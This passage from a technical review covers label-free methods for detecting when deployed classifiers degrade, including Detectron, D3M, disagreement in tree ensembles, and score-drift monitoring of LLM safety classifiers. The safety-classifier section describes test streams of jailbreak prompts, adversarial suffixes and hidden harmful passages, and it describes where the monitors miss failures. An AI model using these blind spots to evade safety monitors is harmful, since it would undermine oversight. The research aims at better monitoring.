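Any growth of the suspect group tends to increase false discoveries. Amoukou and colleagues write that the increase would be substantial only if a shift specifically targeted the rare items with a high predicted error and a low true one. But in the table's second row, the share of items that are both suspect and correctly classified doubles from 1.5% to 3%, which violates the assumption even though the alarm is correct.

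They checked the assumption against the true labels, and it held in about half of their shifts, both for the withheld items and for the census data. In the other half, the excess was often less than one percentage point. An operator could subtract the excess from the lower bound to restore the guarantee, but measuring the excess requires true labels. The sampling margin for 1,000 calibration items is about 4 points and does not shrink as the stream gets longer, so an excess of one point alone would rarely cause a false alarm.

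*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) weakens the assumption to allow more suspect items with low errors, as long as the proxy misses enough high-error items to offset them. The second row of the table satisfies this, because the 1.5-point excess is smaller than the 4% of items that are misclassified but not suspect. The fourth and sixth rows still violate it. The paper also drops the second model and uses the classifier's own uncertainty as the proxy for its error.

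They compared the methods on photographs with gradually increasing noise. When the error was the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the true class, the bound from Amoukou and colleagues raised an alarm slightly later than theirs. When the error was plain misclassification, the older bound was extremely loose and its assumption failed. This may be partly due to the limit on false discoveries. If at most 20% of suspect items may be correctly classified, the estimator has to find items that the classifier gets wrong at least 80% of the time, and many classifiers have few of these. The plug-in test detected the rise in error in only one case.

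Schirmer and colleagues also tested classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data. The older method, which Amoukou and colleagues designed for fixed classifiers, missed a severe shift for three of five updating schemes and raised a false alarm on an unchanged stream for one of them. By contrast, the newer method's assumption failed throughout a severe shift when the classifier stayed fixed. Checking either assumption requires a labelled stream, and Schirmer and colleagues leave a label-free check to future work.

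Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, ran the label-free test of Schirmer and colleagues on a fixed image classifier while the images became noisier. The true running error passed the limit at step 600. The labelled test, which used one labelled image per step, raised an alarm at about step 800. A version that combined those labels with predicted ones raised an alarm at about step 760. The label-free test never raised an alarm.

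## Hospital patients: using disagreement between models as the signal

An error estimator gives one prediction for every new input, even one unlike anything in the old data, where a correct prediction is largely luck. Comparing several classifiers reveals this uncertainty. Classifiers that fit the old labelled data well give nearly the same output where those data determine the answer, but their outputs can differ where the data leave it open. An operator can count these differences without labels. Whenever two classifiers assign different classes to an item, at least one is wrong, so if they differ on 30% of the new items, their error rates add up to at least 30%.

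The ring-shaped stream that Podkopaev and Ramdas constructed is a simple case. In the old data, a straight line and a circle around the central cluster both separate the two classes well. When the ring items later spread all the way around, the line and the circle classify most of the new ones differently.

### Detectron: training models to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this idea into a test called Detectron. It uses the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a batch of new items without labels. For a neural network, Detectron copies the classifier and trains the copy further to predict the true classes of the training items and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new ones. Each of the N new items has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting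 one more training item right. The copy therefore changes its answers on the new items mainly where doing so doesn't make it less accurate on the training items.

Training stops early if the copy's performance on held-out old items falls by more than 5%. Detectron then sets aside the new items on which the copy disagrees with the deployed classifier and trains another copy on the rest, up to a total of five copies. The disagreement rate is the share of new items on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed classifier.

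A flexible model can memorise a few items and disagree on them even if nothing has changed. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on random batches of held-out old items, and raises an alarm only if the disagreement rate on the new batch exceeds 95% of the rates from those runs. Another version averages the class probabilities of all the models, computes the entropy of that average for each item, and compares the old and new entropies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

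Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on three changes that had made a classifier worse. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and from 93% to 81% on images of lymph-node tissue from another hospital. On heart-disease records, the AUROC was 0.88 for patients in Cleveland and Hungary but 0.70 for patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. On the photographs, as the researchers added copies, accuracy rose on the items where all the models still agreed, so the copies had disagreed mostly on items the classifier got wrong.

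Because all three changes were harmful, a test that reacted to every change would also have scored well. Ginsberg and colleagues define a harmful shift as one where models that do well on the old data disagree more on the new data, so this definition does not involve the deployed classifier's errors.

### The three stages of D3M

Detectron retrains models at every check, which requires the old training data. For a hospital, this could mean storing patient records wherever the monitor runs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which replaces the retraining with random sampling.

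The base model is a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution of possible scores per class for each item, where an ordinary network outputs a single score per class. The model averages the class probabilities over these distributions and chooses the class with the highest average.

In the calibration stage, D3M draws a batch of held-out old items, for example 50, and samples 5,000 sets of answers for the batch. For each set, it computes the share of items on which the sampled answer differs from the base model's answer. It then keeps the largest share across the 5,000 sets. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a reference distribution of maximum disagreement rates.

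After deployment, D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new items. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above a high quantile of the reference distribution, such as the 90th percentile for a false-alarm rate of 10%. This stage requires no training, labels or old data. On the tissue images, calibration took about one fifteenth of the computation Detectron needed.

The sampled scores mostly led to the same answers as the base model, because only the last layer varies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw each item's answer separately and at random from the sampled class probabilities, after applying a temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. At a temperature of 1, which they used for every data set except the tissue images, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the base model's is exactly one minus the base model's confidence.

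If the base model is 75% confident about each of 50 items, a typical set of sampled answers differs from the model's top answers on 12 or 13 items, and the highest count among 5,000 sets is about 24. At 65% confidence, the highest count is about 30. At this setting, D3M is therefore close to a test for lower confidence, like the one by Ackerman and colleagues, whereas Detectron searches for rival models that fit the old data.

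### What the guarantees cover

The theory describes an ideal version of D3M. It considers every model of the chosen type whose error rate on the old data is at most a set limit, roughly the base model's own. It finds the largest disagreement between any of these models and the base model on the old data, does the same on the new data, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is larger on the new data. If none of these models disagrees with the base model more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm probability is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training items. If the largest disagreement has risen, the ideal test detects this with high probability, given enough new items.

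These results assume two classes, independent items and a fixed rule that gives each input one true class. If this rule belongs to the chosen model type, it is one of the models the ideal test considers. The rule disagrees with the base model whenever the base model is wrong, so if the base model's error rate rises, at least one good model disagrees with it more often.

More disagreement does not necessarily mean more error. A lemma in the paper shows that it does when disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the base model's old error rate, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than κ. The lemma's condition therefore never holds if the base model's old error rate is above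 zero.

The ideal test can also miss real harm. Suppose the base model errs on 10% of old items and another, equally good model errs on a different 10%, so they disagree on 20%. If the base model's error rate then rises to 18% but no good model disagrees with it on more than 20% of new items, the test is barely more likely to raise an alarm than on an unchanged stream, however many items it uses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a more accurate base model, which limits how much good models can disagree with it on old items.

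The working version of D3M also departs from the ideal one, because the sampled answers with the highest disagreement are much less accurate than the models the theory allows. Nguyen and colleagues found that these answers were 65% accurate on the heart-disease training data, compared with the base model's 76% on held-out patients, and 55% accurate on the photographs, compared with the base model's 70%. They argue that calibration and deployment share the same bias. This is a reason to expect the intended false-alarm rate on an unchanged stream, but it does not extend the theorems to harmful or harmless changes.

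### Results on the three benchmarks

The table shows the share of changed batches in which each test raised an alarm. For D3M, it also shows the standard deviation across ten separately trained runs, in percentage points.

| Test | Heart disease, 10 items | Heart disease, 50 items | Photographs, 10 items | Photographs, 50 items | Tissue images, 10 items | Tissue images, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
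| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old items from new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 100% | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| D3M | 38% ± 19 | 69% ± 33 | 40% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 89% ± 20 | 99% ± 2 |

The comparison gives D3M an advantage. The figures in the other rows come from Ginsberg and colleagues, who set the false-alarm rate at 5%, while Nguyen and colleagues set it at 10% for D3M. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the changed data, which an operator would not have in advance. They left out trained monitors that exceeded the false-alarm limit on unchanged data and continued until they had ten that met it.

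A standard deviation of 33 points means that one monitor may catch nearly every batch of heart patients while another, built in the same way, misses most of them. With 20 patients per batch, D3M detected 25% of the batches, fewer than with 10. But with 200 items per batch, it detected at least 99% on all three data sets, with a standard deviation of at most one point. On the photographs, raising the temperature from 2 to 10 cut detection from nearly 100% to 34%.

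### Harmless change in hospital records

The main test of false alarms used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in GEMINI, a Canadian research database on general internal medicine. The base model used about 900 features, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours, to predict death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients admitted up to mid-2017 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021.

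The patients changed over this period, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's AUROC hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while three detectors that measure the distance between old and new inputs "heavily flag these changes", according to the project's web page. The paper shows the alarm rates only in a graph, without exact numbers.

Whether the change was harmless depends on the measure. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but the share of patients who died ranged from 3.0% to 4.5% across the half-years. At a fixed alert threshold, the share of alerts that were false could have changed even though the ranking of patients stayed as good.

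To test a harmful change, the researchers trained another base model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. As the share of older patients grew, the AUROC fell clearly, and D3M and the other detectors raised more alarms. The low alarm rate over time and the alarms for older patients came from two different base models, so the experiments do not show that a single monitor can stay quiet during harmless change and raise alarms during harmful change.

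### Disagreement in streaming tree ensembles

Disagreement worked less well in a study of a different kind of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) examines ensembles of incremental decision trees, which learn continuously from a stream and add a split only when the evidence for it is strong. These ensembles are a standard choice for fast streams of tabular data.

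Their detector splits each batch into two consecutive windows. The current ensemble of 100 trees predicts one of two classes for each item, and the detector flips these pseudo-labels to the other class. It then makes two copies of the ensemble and trains one on each window with the flipped labels. In each copy, it computes how often each pair of trees disagrees. It compares the two sets of rates with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and raises an alarm if they differ significantly.

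With 100 trees there are 4,950 pairs, so a gap of less than 0.03 can be significant at the 5% level. The standard test also assumes that the values are independent, which they aren't, because each tree appears in 99 pairs. Detectron and D3M avoid this problem by calibrating on whole batches of old data.

Sá Neves and colleagues compared their detector with detectors that see the true errors and detectors that see only the inputs, using artificial streams of 90,000 items with five changes each. They also ran their detector on ensembles of small neural networks. The table averages their results over six of the streams.

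| Detector | Information used | Delay, sudden changes | False alarms, sudden changes | Delay, gradual changes | False alarms, gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, trees | Inputs and predictions | 2,053 items | 9.7 | 2,250 items | 6.0 |
| Disagreement, neural networks | Inputs and predictions | 842 items | 1.2 | 1,648 items | 2.0 |
| HDDM_A | True errors | 450 items | 3.5 | 2,234 items | 1.2 |
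| ADWIN | True errors | 972 items | 3.0 | 3,375 items | 1.0 |
| IBDD | Inputs | 65 items | 111 | 234 items | 38 |

For sudden changes, disagreement between trees was slower than both detectors that used true errors and raised about three times as many false alarms. For gradual changes, it was about as fast as HDDM_A and faster than ADWIN, but still raised more false alarms. Disagreement between neural networks did well on both kinds of change without labels. IBDD reacted almost at once, but it raised so many false alarms that its speed is of little use.

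Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the weak result to the trees' lack of plasticity, the ability to change in response to new training data. Suppose a leaf has seen 900 items of class A and 100 of class B, and 200 flipped items labelled B arrive. The leaf still predicts A by 900 to 300, whether the new items resemble the old ones or come from a part of the leaf with no old data. A neural network adjusts many weights with each item, so its predictions can change more easily where the old data do not constrain them.

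This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Detectron worked well with boosted trees on the heart-disease data, where it trained new trees on the old and new items together. The difficulty therefore seems to come from updating existing trees a little at a time, or from other features of the streaming detector, such as comparing two neighbouring windows.

### Shared mistakes and needless alarms

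How much the models disagree depends on which alternatives the monitor allows. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with data that a quadratic curve separates. Straight lines are too simple to disagree even on distant new items, while polynomials of degree three or more disagree even on items close to the old data. The ring-shaped stream shows how this affects the alarm.

| Deployed classifier | Models allowed as alternatives | Disagreement after the change | True error after the change | Result |
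|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Straight lines | Small | Up to a third | Missed |
| Straight line | Lines and circles | Up to a third | Up to a third | Correct alarm |
| Circle around the cluster | Lines and circles | Up to a third | Almost none | False alarm |

In the bottom row, the deployed classifier is right everywhere, but the old data don't rule out the line. The alarm is correct in one sense, since an operator with only the old data would have no reason to trust the circle over the line. But the classifier has not become worse, and only labels from the new part of the ring could show this.

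Models that all fit the old labels make the same mistake when the labels change. In the earlier example of fevers that become viral, every model trained on the old patients still links fever to bacteria. In the two-class example, moving the average of class 1 from 2 to 1.5 raises the error rate by almost half. But one minus the classifier's average confidence, which determines D3M's disagreement rate, rises only from 15.9% to 18.1%. When class 1 reaches an average of 0, half of all items are misclassified, yet this figure returns to 15.9%. Detectron's retraining would not help either, because the old labels firmly assign these inputs to class 0.

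D3M can also miss a new kind of patient, because all its sampled answers use the same internal representation of an item. If the network represents the new patient exactly like a familiar one, the sampled answers for the two follow the same distribution, so the new patient adds no disagreement.

Disagreement also rises when more items arrive from a region where the classes overlap. Suppose a hospital starts to admit more borderline patients, half of whom die whatever their readings. The base model's confidence falls, its error rate rises, and D3M raises an alarm. But P(Y|X) has not changed, and a new model trained on these patients would make the same errors. Confidence may be just as low for a patient unlike any in the old data, but in that case more labels could improve the model. Because D3M draws its answers from the class probabilities, its disagreement rate combines uncertainty from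 overlapping classes with uncertainty from too little data.

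## Safety classifiers for language models: monitoring the score distribution

D3M's disagreement rate is close to a test for lower confidence, and an operator can monitor a classifier's scores directly with much less computation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested score monitoring on the safety classifiers that operators run alongside language models. A safety classifier reads a user's prompt or the model's reply and estimates the probability that the text is harmful as a score between 0 and 1. The system blocks texts that score above a threshold or sends them to a person for review.

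True labels rarely arrive in time. No later event reveals whether a prompt was harmful, the way default or repayment eventually settles the outcome of a loan, so someone has to read the prompt and apply a written policy. Leong notes that operators who check accuracy only periodically may discover a fault days or weeks after it begins.

### A sliding window of scores

Leong tested four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five sets: harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o, prompts in Singlish (Singaporean English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and harmful prompts with a machine-generated suffix. Leong ran each combination of classifier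 and set with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

The monitor uses the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream as a fixed reference. After each new prompt, it computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic between the reference and the most recent 100 or 200 scores. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams that contained no change, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. This threshold accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of about the same length.

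The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted a run as a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none on a separate stream of 500 harmless prompts. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms: 68 had an alarm before the change and 45 had one on the separate stream, including 7 that had both.

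With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, so about 40% of the window came from the new set when the alarm sounded. With a window of 200, the delay was 45.6 prompts. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. They could be higher on fresh prompts, because the thresholds were set partly on the prompts in these streams.

### What the alarms responded to

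The table gives the average delay in prompts for each combination, over both window sizes.

| Set of prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

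At prompt 501, the stream went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, and the wording also changed. The classifier may also have started to make more errors. Any of these could have moved the scores. Leong states that the benchmark measures the detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

The alarm can go off even when the classifier makes no errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the window holds 100 prompts. A perfect classifier gives every harmless prompt a low score and every harmful one a high score, so the largest gap between the window and the reference reaches 0.2 after 20 harmful prompts. If the classifier scores half of the harmful prompts like harmless ones, the gap reaches 0.2 after about 40. If it scores all of them like harmless ones, it misses every harmful prompt and the alarm never goes off.

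In this design, a fast alarm can therefore indicate that the classifier still works. The long delays for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on reworded and Singlish prompts might mean that these classifiers missed more of those prompts. But their scores on harmless prompts also vary more, which could slow the alarm, and the study has no accuracy figures to distinguish between these explanations.

The long texts show that wording probably matters on its own. Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. Yet for all four classifiers, the alarm came sooner on this set than on the reworded prompts, most of which were harmful. In a sample of the reworded set that Leong checked by hand, 14% to 20% of the texts were refusals from the model asked to reword them. In a small rerun without the refusals Leong could identify, the monitor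 still detected every change, with similar delays.

### A design that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of class proportions and wording, a study would have to change one while holding the other fixed. For example, if 3% of the prompts in a stream are harmful, the researcher could raise this share to 9% in some runs by drawing more harmful prompts from the same collection, as Evans and G'Sell did with dengue patients. In other runs, the researcher could keep the share at 3% and reword both harmful and harmless prompts.

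The researcher cannot set errors directly, and either change can cause them, so people would have to label a sample from before and after the change in every run. The researcher could then compare how often the monitor raises alarms in reworded streams where the error rate rose and in those where it did not. If the monitor raises alarms equally often in both, its alarms do not indicate whether accuracy has changed.

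*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) holds the harmful share fixed in this way. It starts with 6,642 human-labeled answers from four language models and uses 2,746 of them, selected so that half of the answers from every combination of model and prompting method are harmful. Four AI judges, including Llama Guard 3, classified these answers with an average accuracy only slightly better than chance. Because the harmful share is the same in every combination, differences in accuracy between combinations must come from the source and style of the text, apart from sampling noise.

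The near-chance figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The study also did not include a drift monitor, so it does not show whether one would have detected the judges' errors from their scores.

### False alarms under mixed traffic

Leong's unchanged streams came from a single collection of harmless prompts, while real users write about many things. To measure the effect of this variety, Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources. About half came from the original collection, and the rest were chat prompts, longer conversations, creative writing and code. On this mix, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold on a representative sample of the mix.

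The rate on real traffic could be even higher, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. This kept the classifier's clearest false positives out of the stream, but the test still reacted to the small differences that remained. Recalibration raises the threshold, which makes the test less sensitive, and it works only while the mix of topics stays similar. Leong ran this experiment only on DeBERTa.

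Real streams are also unlikely to turn almost entirely harmful from one prompt to the next. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. In Leong's simulations for DeBERTa, the sliding-window test detected at least 80% of the changes only once 20% of prompts came from the changed set. A CUSUM detector, the kind that Evans and G'Sell used, needed only 4%, but took 931 prompts on average to detect a change. Leong could not establish how CUSUM behaves under mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run, but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of the same experiment.

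### Accuracy that collapses while confidence stays high

A classifier can also lose accuracy without a matching drop in confidence. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that take a language model's embeddings as input. Updating the language model changes its embeddings, so a classifier trained on the old ones may no longer be accurate.

In one study, researchers trained a simple linear classifier to recognise toxic comments, using 10,000 comments split evenly between toxic and harmless. They then simulated updates by adding noise to the embeddings of the test comments. At a noise level of 0.028, the AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

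A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and its confidence depends on how far that sum is from zero. Noise adds a random amount to each sum, which moves many comments to the wrong side of zero but does not systematically bring the sums closer to it. If equal numbers of comments cross in each direction, the flagged rate also stays the same.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from their noise. The noise also turned the embedding by more than the degree or two they describe, because their formula adds independent noise to each of 896 coordinates. At a level of 0.028, this noise has a typical length of 0.84, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by about 40 degrees. A test on the embeddings, such as DriftLens, would probably detect a change of that size.

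A two-sample test on a few hundred items would probably detect a fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73, but the operator could not tell from the size of the fall that the classifier had become useless. Sahoo and colleagues do not establish whether a simpler monitor would have caught the failure. They recommend retraining the classifier and testing it on labelled data after every update to the language model.

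### Flagged rates checked against human labels

Human checks of flagged texts have found large differences between classifiers run on the same texts. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several safety classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. Annotators checked every text that at least one classifier had flagged, using each classifier's own definition of unsafe content. The last column is the product of the two before it.

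| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Flags that were correct | Correct flags as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 2.8% | 78% | 2.2% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 3.7% | 67% | 2.5% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.9% | 32% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.8% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 17.9% | 8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 19.4% | 11% | 2.2% |

The flagged rate varied by a factor of seven, but the share of correct flags varied only from 1.4% to 2.5%, so nearly all the extra flags were false. Nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier passed, so the number of missed harmful prompts is unknown.

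The two versions of Bielik Guard differ only in a corrected threshold for crime. This correction cut the flags from 110 to 85, and about 17 of the 25 removed flags were false. An operator who saw only the flagged rate could easily have mistaken the effect of the update for a drop in harmful prompts.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common harmful texts are. *Baszta* (2026), a study of another Polish classifier, notes that detectors that flag many texts score well on a test set where 43.7% of the texts are harmful, but their precision falls to single digits on real traffic. Precision can therefore drop after deployment even if neither the classifier nor the wording of the texts has changed.

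A change in the review rule can have the same effect as an update. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to search conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The judge read each conversation four times and flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 224 of 10,000 from December. In September one positive reading was enough for a flag, but in December the researchers required three because clinicians could not keep up with the false positives. Under the December rule, September would have had 258 flags, and the remaining drop to 224 could be due to chance.

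They also had clinicians review 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The clinicians found 6 with real signs of risk. Under the December rule, the judge flagged 11, including all 6. With only 6 true cases, the judge's true-positive rate could be as low as 54%.

When AI judges follow a written policy, its wording can also change their verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed enforcement rules to the instructions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the judges' ordinary variation between runs.

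*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the stream. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, and the current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can cause a lasting shift in their scores. If the operator also recomputed the anchors' embeddings after each update of the language model, the anchors would reveal the kind of collapse that Sahoo and colleagues simulated. The anchors can't show how well an unchanged classifier handles new kinds of text, because its scores on them stay the same.

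Measuring how much content breaks a policy requires labels for current items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this. Every day, an AI model labels a sample of the content that users viewed, and the company estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about half of the items labelled as violations are false positives. Labelling errors therefore tend to push the estimate up, and the team treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has labelled the same items again and experts have checked the ones that most affect the estimate.

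When the errors become too large to ignore, Dobi and colleagues correct the estimate with the formula Lipton and colleagues used for label shift. They take the true-positive and false-positive rates from a current human-labeled sample, so the correction does not assume that these rates have stayed the same since training.

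## Labelling a few items after an alarm

Pinterest can correct its estimate because people keep labelling current items. An operator who gets an alarm can do the same on a much smaller scale. In the worked example from the first section, three different changes explain the rise in the flagged rate to 17.75% equally well, but each would leave a different share of real cases among the flagged items. That share was 67% before the rise. It would now be 76% if prevalence rose, 51% if the false-positive rate rose, and still 67% under covariate shift.

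### How many items to check

A small random sample of flagged items can distinguish the 76% share of true cases expected if prevalence rose from the 51% expected if the false-positive rate rose. With the higher false-positive rate as the hypothesis to reject, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 22 flagged items to detect a rise in prevalence with a probability of 80%, by the usual normal approximation. An exact test needs 24, because the number of cases is a whole number. The operator draws 24 flagged items at random, finds their true classes, and concludes that prevalence rose if at least 17 are cases. The operator reaches this conclusion in 80% of samples if prevalence rose and in 4% if the false-positive rate did.

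The same rule does not work for covariate shift, because that would produce 17 or more cases in 42% of samples. Telling 67% from 76% takes about 140 checks, and telling 51% from 67% takes about 58. The comparison that needs the fewest checks is also the most urgent, since it tests whether half the flags are now wrong. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the highest scores will usually overestimate the share of real cases.

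Labels on flagged items give no information about missed cases. Suppose 76% of flagged items are cases, and these correct flags make up 13.5% of the stream. This result fits a prevalence of 15% with a true-positive rate of 90%, but it also fits a prevalence of 27% with a true-positive rate of 50%, in which case the classifier misses half of all cases. Only labels on unflagged items can distinguish the two.

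These two possibilities are easy to separate, since cases would make up 1.8% of unflagged items in one and 16% in the other. A smaller change is much harder to detect. Before the rise, 1.2% of unflagged items were cases. If prevalence rose to 15% and the true-positive rate stayed the same, that share would rise to 1.8% (1.5 of 82.25). To tell 1.2% from 1.8%, reviewers would have to label about 1,900 unflagged items, and they would expect to find 22 cases at the lower share or 35 at the higher. At two minutes per item, that is 63 hours of work, compared with 48 minutes for the 24 flagged items.

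### Request-and-Reverify

In *Request-and-Reverify*, Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) automate the decision to ask for labels. A first test monitors the stream without labels. If it detects a possible change, the system requests labels for the items around that point and runs a second test on them. If the second test does not confirm the change, the system discards the alarm and restarts the first test.

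They built two versions. HHT-CU monitors the classifier's uncertainty, which it measures as the distance between the class probabilities and a list with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other. With two classes, this distance is √2 × (1 − confidence). The first test compares the average uncertainty of the first *n* items with the average over all *n* + *m* items so far, and rejects if

average over all items − average over first n ≥ √((K − 1)/K) × √(m × ln(1/α) / (2n(n + m)))

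Here K is the number of classes and α is the significance level, which Yu and colleagues set at 1%. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent values is likely to stray by chance. With two classes, 1,000 early items and 200 later ones, the threshold is 0.014. The classifier's average confidence on the later items would have to be about 6 points lower than before to reach it.

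The second test in HHT-CU requests as many labels on each side of the suspected change as the developers used to train the original classifier. It trains a new classifier on the older half and measures its error on the newer half, then does the reverse. It repeats this many times with the items shuffled between the halves. If either original error rate is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, the test confirms the change, and HHT-CU retrains the deployed classifier on the newer labels.

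HHT-AG first runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input feature, comparing a reference window with a sliding window of the same size, and raises an alarm if any single feature differs at the 0.1% level. It then applies a two-dimensional version of the test to each feature paired with the true class. This second test guards against chance alarms but offers little protection against harmless covariate shift. Any change in a feature's distribution also changes the joint distribution of that feature and the class, so with enough items the second test will confirm the change.

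Yu and colleagues compared both versions with other detectors on eight artificial data sets, each with four sudden changes. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over a range of permitted delays. On seven of the data sets, HHT-CU had a precision between 0.49 and 0.92 and requested labels for 13% to 35% of the items. HHT-AG had a precision between 0.15 and 0.66 and requested labels for 34% to 98%. HHT-CU was more precise on all seven than DDM, a standard detector that uses the true class of every item. HDDM, a stronger detector that also uses every label, beat HHT-CU on five of them.

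The researchers also ran the detectors on three real streams: newsgroup messages (USENET1), typing patterns (Keystroke) and body positions (Posture). The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each detector controlling when it was retrained, and the share of items that needed labels.

| Stream | No retraining | HHT-CU | HHT-AG | HDDM (labels for every item) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENET1 | 57% | 85%, with 31% labelled | 57%, with none labelled | 83% |
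| Keystroke | 56% | 88%, with 14% labelled | 81%, with 57% labelled | 86% |
| Posture | 46% | 56%, with 15% labelled | 55%, with 18% labelled | 56% |

On USENET1, HHT-AG's first test never rejected, so the system requested no labels and the classifier did as badly as one that was never updated. This can happen with any change the first test misses, because the second test runs only after the first one rejects. On the eighth artificial data set, the inputs kept the same distribution while their classes changed, and both versions of HHT requested no labels and detected nothing. DDM and HDDM, which use the true errors, scored 0.94 and 0.98 on it. This kind of system would also have missed Solozobov's flipped loan outcomes, since none of the four label-free monitors responded to them.

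HHT-CU can also miss changes that do alter the inputs. It would request no labels after the label shift in the two-class example, because that shift leaves the average confidence unchanged.

### Labels that do not wait for an alarm

One remedy is to label a few items all the time. Cao combines this with labelling triggered by a shift in the inputs. The shift switches on labelling for every item, but only the labels can raise an alarm, so a harmless input shift cannot raise one by itself. A second channel labels items in short bursts whether or not the inputs shift, to catch errors that rise while the inputs stay the same.

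Sparse labelling takes time to notice a change. If the operator labels one item in 100, a change just after a label goes unobserved for the next 99 items. Cao proves that no clever schedule based only on past labels can avoid this cost. In the worst case, the delay is at least roughly

ln A / h + 1/b

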